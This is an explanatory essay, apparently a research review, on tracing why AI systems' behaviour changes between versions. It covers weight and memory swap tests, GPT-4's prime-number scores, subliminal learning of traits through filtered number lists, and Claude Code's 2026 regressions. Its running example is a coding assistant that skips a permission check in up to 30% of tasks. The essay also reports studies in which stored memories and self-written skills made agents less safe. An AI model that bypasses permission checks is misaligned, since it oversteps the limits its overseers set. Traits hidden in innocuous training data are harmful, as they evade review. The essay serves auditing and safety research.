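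Gringras (2026) shows in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that the choice of scoring method can change a study's results. Changing otherwise identical questions from multiple choice to open-ended, and the scoring method to suit, moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Scoring refusals by keyword instead of with a language model would have changed four of five exploratory findings, reversing some.

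### Locating the fault in the coding assistant

Suppose the assistant skipped the permission check in 2% of test tasks in March and 20% in April. Between the two tests, the vendor released a new checkpoint and the assistant saved many new notes.

The vendor should begin by running the March system again with nothing changed, because agents don't give the same result every time. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses (the software that supplies a coding model's instructions and tools). On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating a run with the same harness. Without the repeats, someone could have attributed chance differences to the harness.

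Next, the vendor can run the old weights with April's notes in memory, and the new weights with an empty memory. If the old weights skip the check in 20% of tasks and the new weights skip it in only 2%, the notes are the cause. The opposite result would point to the new checkpoint. If neither combination reproduces the problem, the vendor should look at changes to the instructions and tools, or at how the new weights and the notes work together.

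Zhao and colleagues did the memory half of this experiment. They gave seven models memories from harmless tasks, and all seven became less safe. The swap shows that memory caused the change, but not what memory changed in the agents. In some cases where memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the agent had previously failed only because it formatted its commands badly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, this was the main reason for the switch in 38.9% of such cases. Memory had made those agents more competent at harmful tasks, but not necessarily more willing to do them.

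Mao and colleagues narrowed the cause further by recording which skills each agent wrote, retrieved and followed. The skill-writing method SkillOpt produced very general unsafe skills on the agent OpenClaw, but in the final session the agent never retrieved them and did no harm. Another method, AutoSkill, led to harm in 14.7% of final tasks on OpenClaw and 29.3% on Codex. Testing only the skill library would not have shown these differences.

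If the notes caused the change, the vendor can delete the original bad note, keep everything the agent has written since, and test again. Any remaining violations may come from summaries or skills based on that note. The vendor also needs to test descendants separately. For example, if it trained a smaller model on April's transcripts, it can give that model an empty memory and compare it with a similar model trained on March's transcripts. If only the April model skips the check, the habit has probably passed into its weights through the training data, and clearing the notes won't remove it.

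### When the blame does not divide

Swapping parts gives a clean answer only if their effects add up. Suppose the full set of tests gives these rates of skipped checks:

| | Empty memory | April's memory |
|---|---|---|
| March's weights | 2% | 6% |
| April's weights | 5% | 30% |

The notes alone add 4 points and the new weights alone add 3, but together they add 28. The remaining 21 points come from the interaction between the two. Perhaps the new model follows the notes more closely than the old one did.

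An investigator who changes the memory first would attribute 4 points of the increase to the memory and 24 to the weights. One who changes the weights first would attribute 3 points to the weights and 25 to the memory. Averaging the two orders gives 14.5 points to the memory and 13.5 to the weights. This average, known as the Shapley value, is a fair convention for dividing the increase, but neither part would cause an increase of that size by itself. The vendor can choose a repair without it, since clearing the notes would bring the rate down to 5% and restoring the old weights would bring it down to 6%.

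Whether two changes interact can depend on the scale. If the last figure had been 15%, the notes and the new weights together would have added 13 percentage points instead of the expected 7, which is an interaction. But someone who compared ratios would find none, because the notes alone multiply the old model's rate by 3, the new weights alone multiply it by 2.5, and $2\% \times 3 \times 2.5 = 15\%$.

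In real systems, the effect of one component often depends on another. Liu and Han found that the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than its rivals with one model, but 14 points higher than one of them with another. Gringras gave several models the same questions about flattery through software that splits a task into parts. This lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, effects that an average over models would hide.

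*MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs. The results apply only to the models and harnesses tested, so a vendor that knows how its notes affected the old checkpoint still has to test them with the new one.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A careful comparison can still mislead if the test doesn't distinguish a habit from an ability. The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 releases by asking each whether 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

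However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could have scored 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a test of the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The article concludes that the models' default guess had reversed and that both versions were about equally bad at the task.

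Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test in a revised version of their paper. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The March score is well above guessing, but the June score is about what a model would get by always answering "composite", which GPT-4 nearly always did that month.

The two tests used different kinds of composites, which helps to explain the disagreement. The critics excluded numbers with factors below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. If the March version did as well on primes as in the first test, it must have recognised about 70% of these easier composites. The critics' results suggest that it mostly guessed on harder ones.

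There was also a real change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. Asking the March version to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version ignored the request and gained almost nothing, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Customers whose software relied on that instruction lost nearly all of its benefit. But fine-tuning can suppress an ability without removing it. To show that the ability was gone, researchers would have needed to get the June version to write out its working and find that it still failed.

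The code test had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's replies would run exactly as written. The June version did worse partly because it added extra text around its code. According to AI as Normal Technology, the study didn't check whether the code was correct.

### Traits passed on through number sequences

Tracing a habit through training data is harder still, because the data may contain nothing that looks like the habit. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply containing anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining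 lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. In some cases, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, depends on the two models starting from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a small change $\Delta\theta_T$ to those weights gives the teacher its preference. This changes its outputs on the number prompts by about $J\Delta\theta_T$, where $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error as its loss, its weights change by

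$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta J^{\top} J\,\Delta\theta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change, or at worst not at all, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. In their experiments, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent weights.

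The effect is often fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

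Tang and colleagues showed in October 2026 that neither LoRA nor shared starting weights is necessary for preferences to transfer from teacher to student, though shared origins make transfer much stronger. In experiments with small models, 97% of students that shared their teacher's original model ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students beat every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Some preferences also passed between different model families.

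The number lists were also more closely related to the trait than they looked. The teacher used certain numbers slightly more often, which a filter for words about cats can't catch. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number, and these still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in one model family and 5% to 36% in another.

These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, so they don't show how easily a habit such as skipping permission checks would pass between large commercial models. But they do suggest that a vendor testing descendants needs a control model trained on similar data from a teacher without the habit, because fine-tuning on number lists can change a student in other ways. The vendor should also test under several system prompts, because a descendant that behaves well with an empty prompt may behave differently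 with the one used in training.

### What researchers have tried and what outsiders need

Researchers have already used several of the comparisons that Gong and colleagues propose. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of a commercial model. Zhao and colleagues compared agents that kept their experience with agents that didn't, as did Mao and colleagues. Shao and colleagues followed a training run. The subliminal learning experiments compared descendants with controls, though in models far smaller than commercial ones.

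The selection measure has been used much less. Gong and colleagues illustrate it with invented numbers, and applying it to a real product requires access to the candidates the developer rejected. Outsiders may never see these, as with Meta's private entries on Chatbot Arena. Research on agents that learn from experience also has such gaps. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes that evaluations that follow a change from one stage to the next can still leave out earlier selection decisions or the results of later repairs.

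A case from 2026 shows how difficult diagnosis can be even with full access. In March and April, users complained that the coding assistant Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product, none of which involved new weights:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant respond faster.
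- From March 26, a bug made the assistant repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- On April 16, a new instruction told the model to keep its messages short, which reduced the quality of its code.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic quickly confirmed that its service for outside developers, which gives direct access to the models, was unaffected, which suggested that the weights were not the cause. But its ordinary tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to detect. The company found the effect of the April instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It had fixed all three problems by April 20.

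InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Users can tell from such logs when an assistant began to behave differently, but they can't restore the vendor's old instructions or run its previous checkpoint to find out why.

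To make the comparisons themselves, outsiders would need records that only the developer usually has:

| Record | What it would let outsiders do |
|---|---|
| Continued access to dated checkpoints | Run old and new weights on the same test |
| Every version of the instructions, tools, routing and default settings, with dates | Restore one product change at a time |
| Copies of the memory and skills, with the origin of each entry | Give new memory to old weights, and find entries derived from a bad note |
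| Rejected candidates, their scores and each version of the evaluator | Measure the risk added by selection, and rescore the candidates |
| The models and data behind each new checkpoint | Choose suitable controls and test for inherited traits |

Developers wouldn't have to publish all of this. Memories can contain private information, and a rejected candidate may be dangerous, so an auditor could run the tests on the developer's own computers. The developer would still have to keep the old versions, because once it deletes a checkpoint, nobody can run the old weights with the new memory. In 2023, OpenAI maintained its dated versions of GPT-4 for only a few months, according to AI as Normal Technology.
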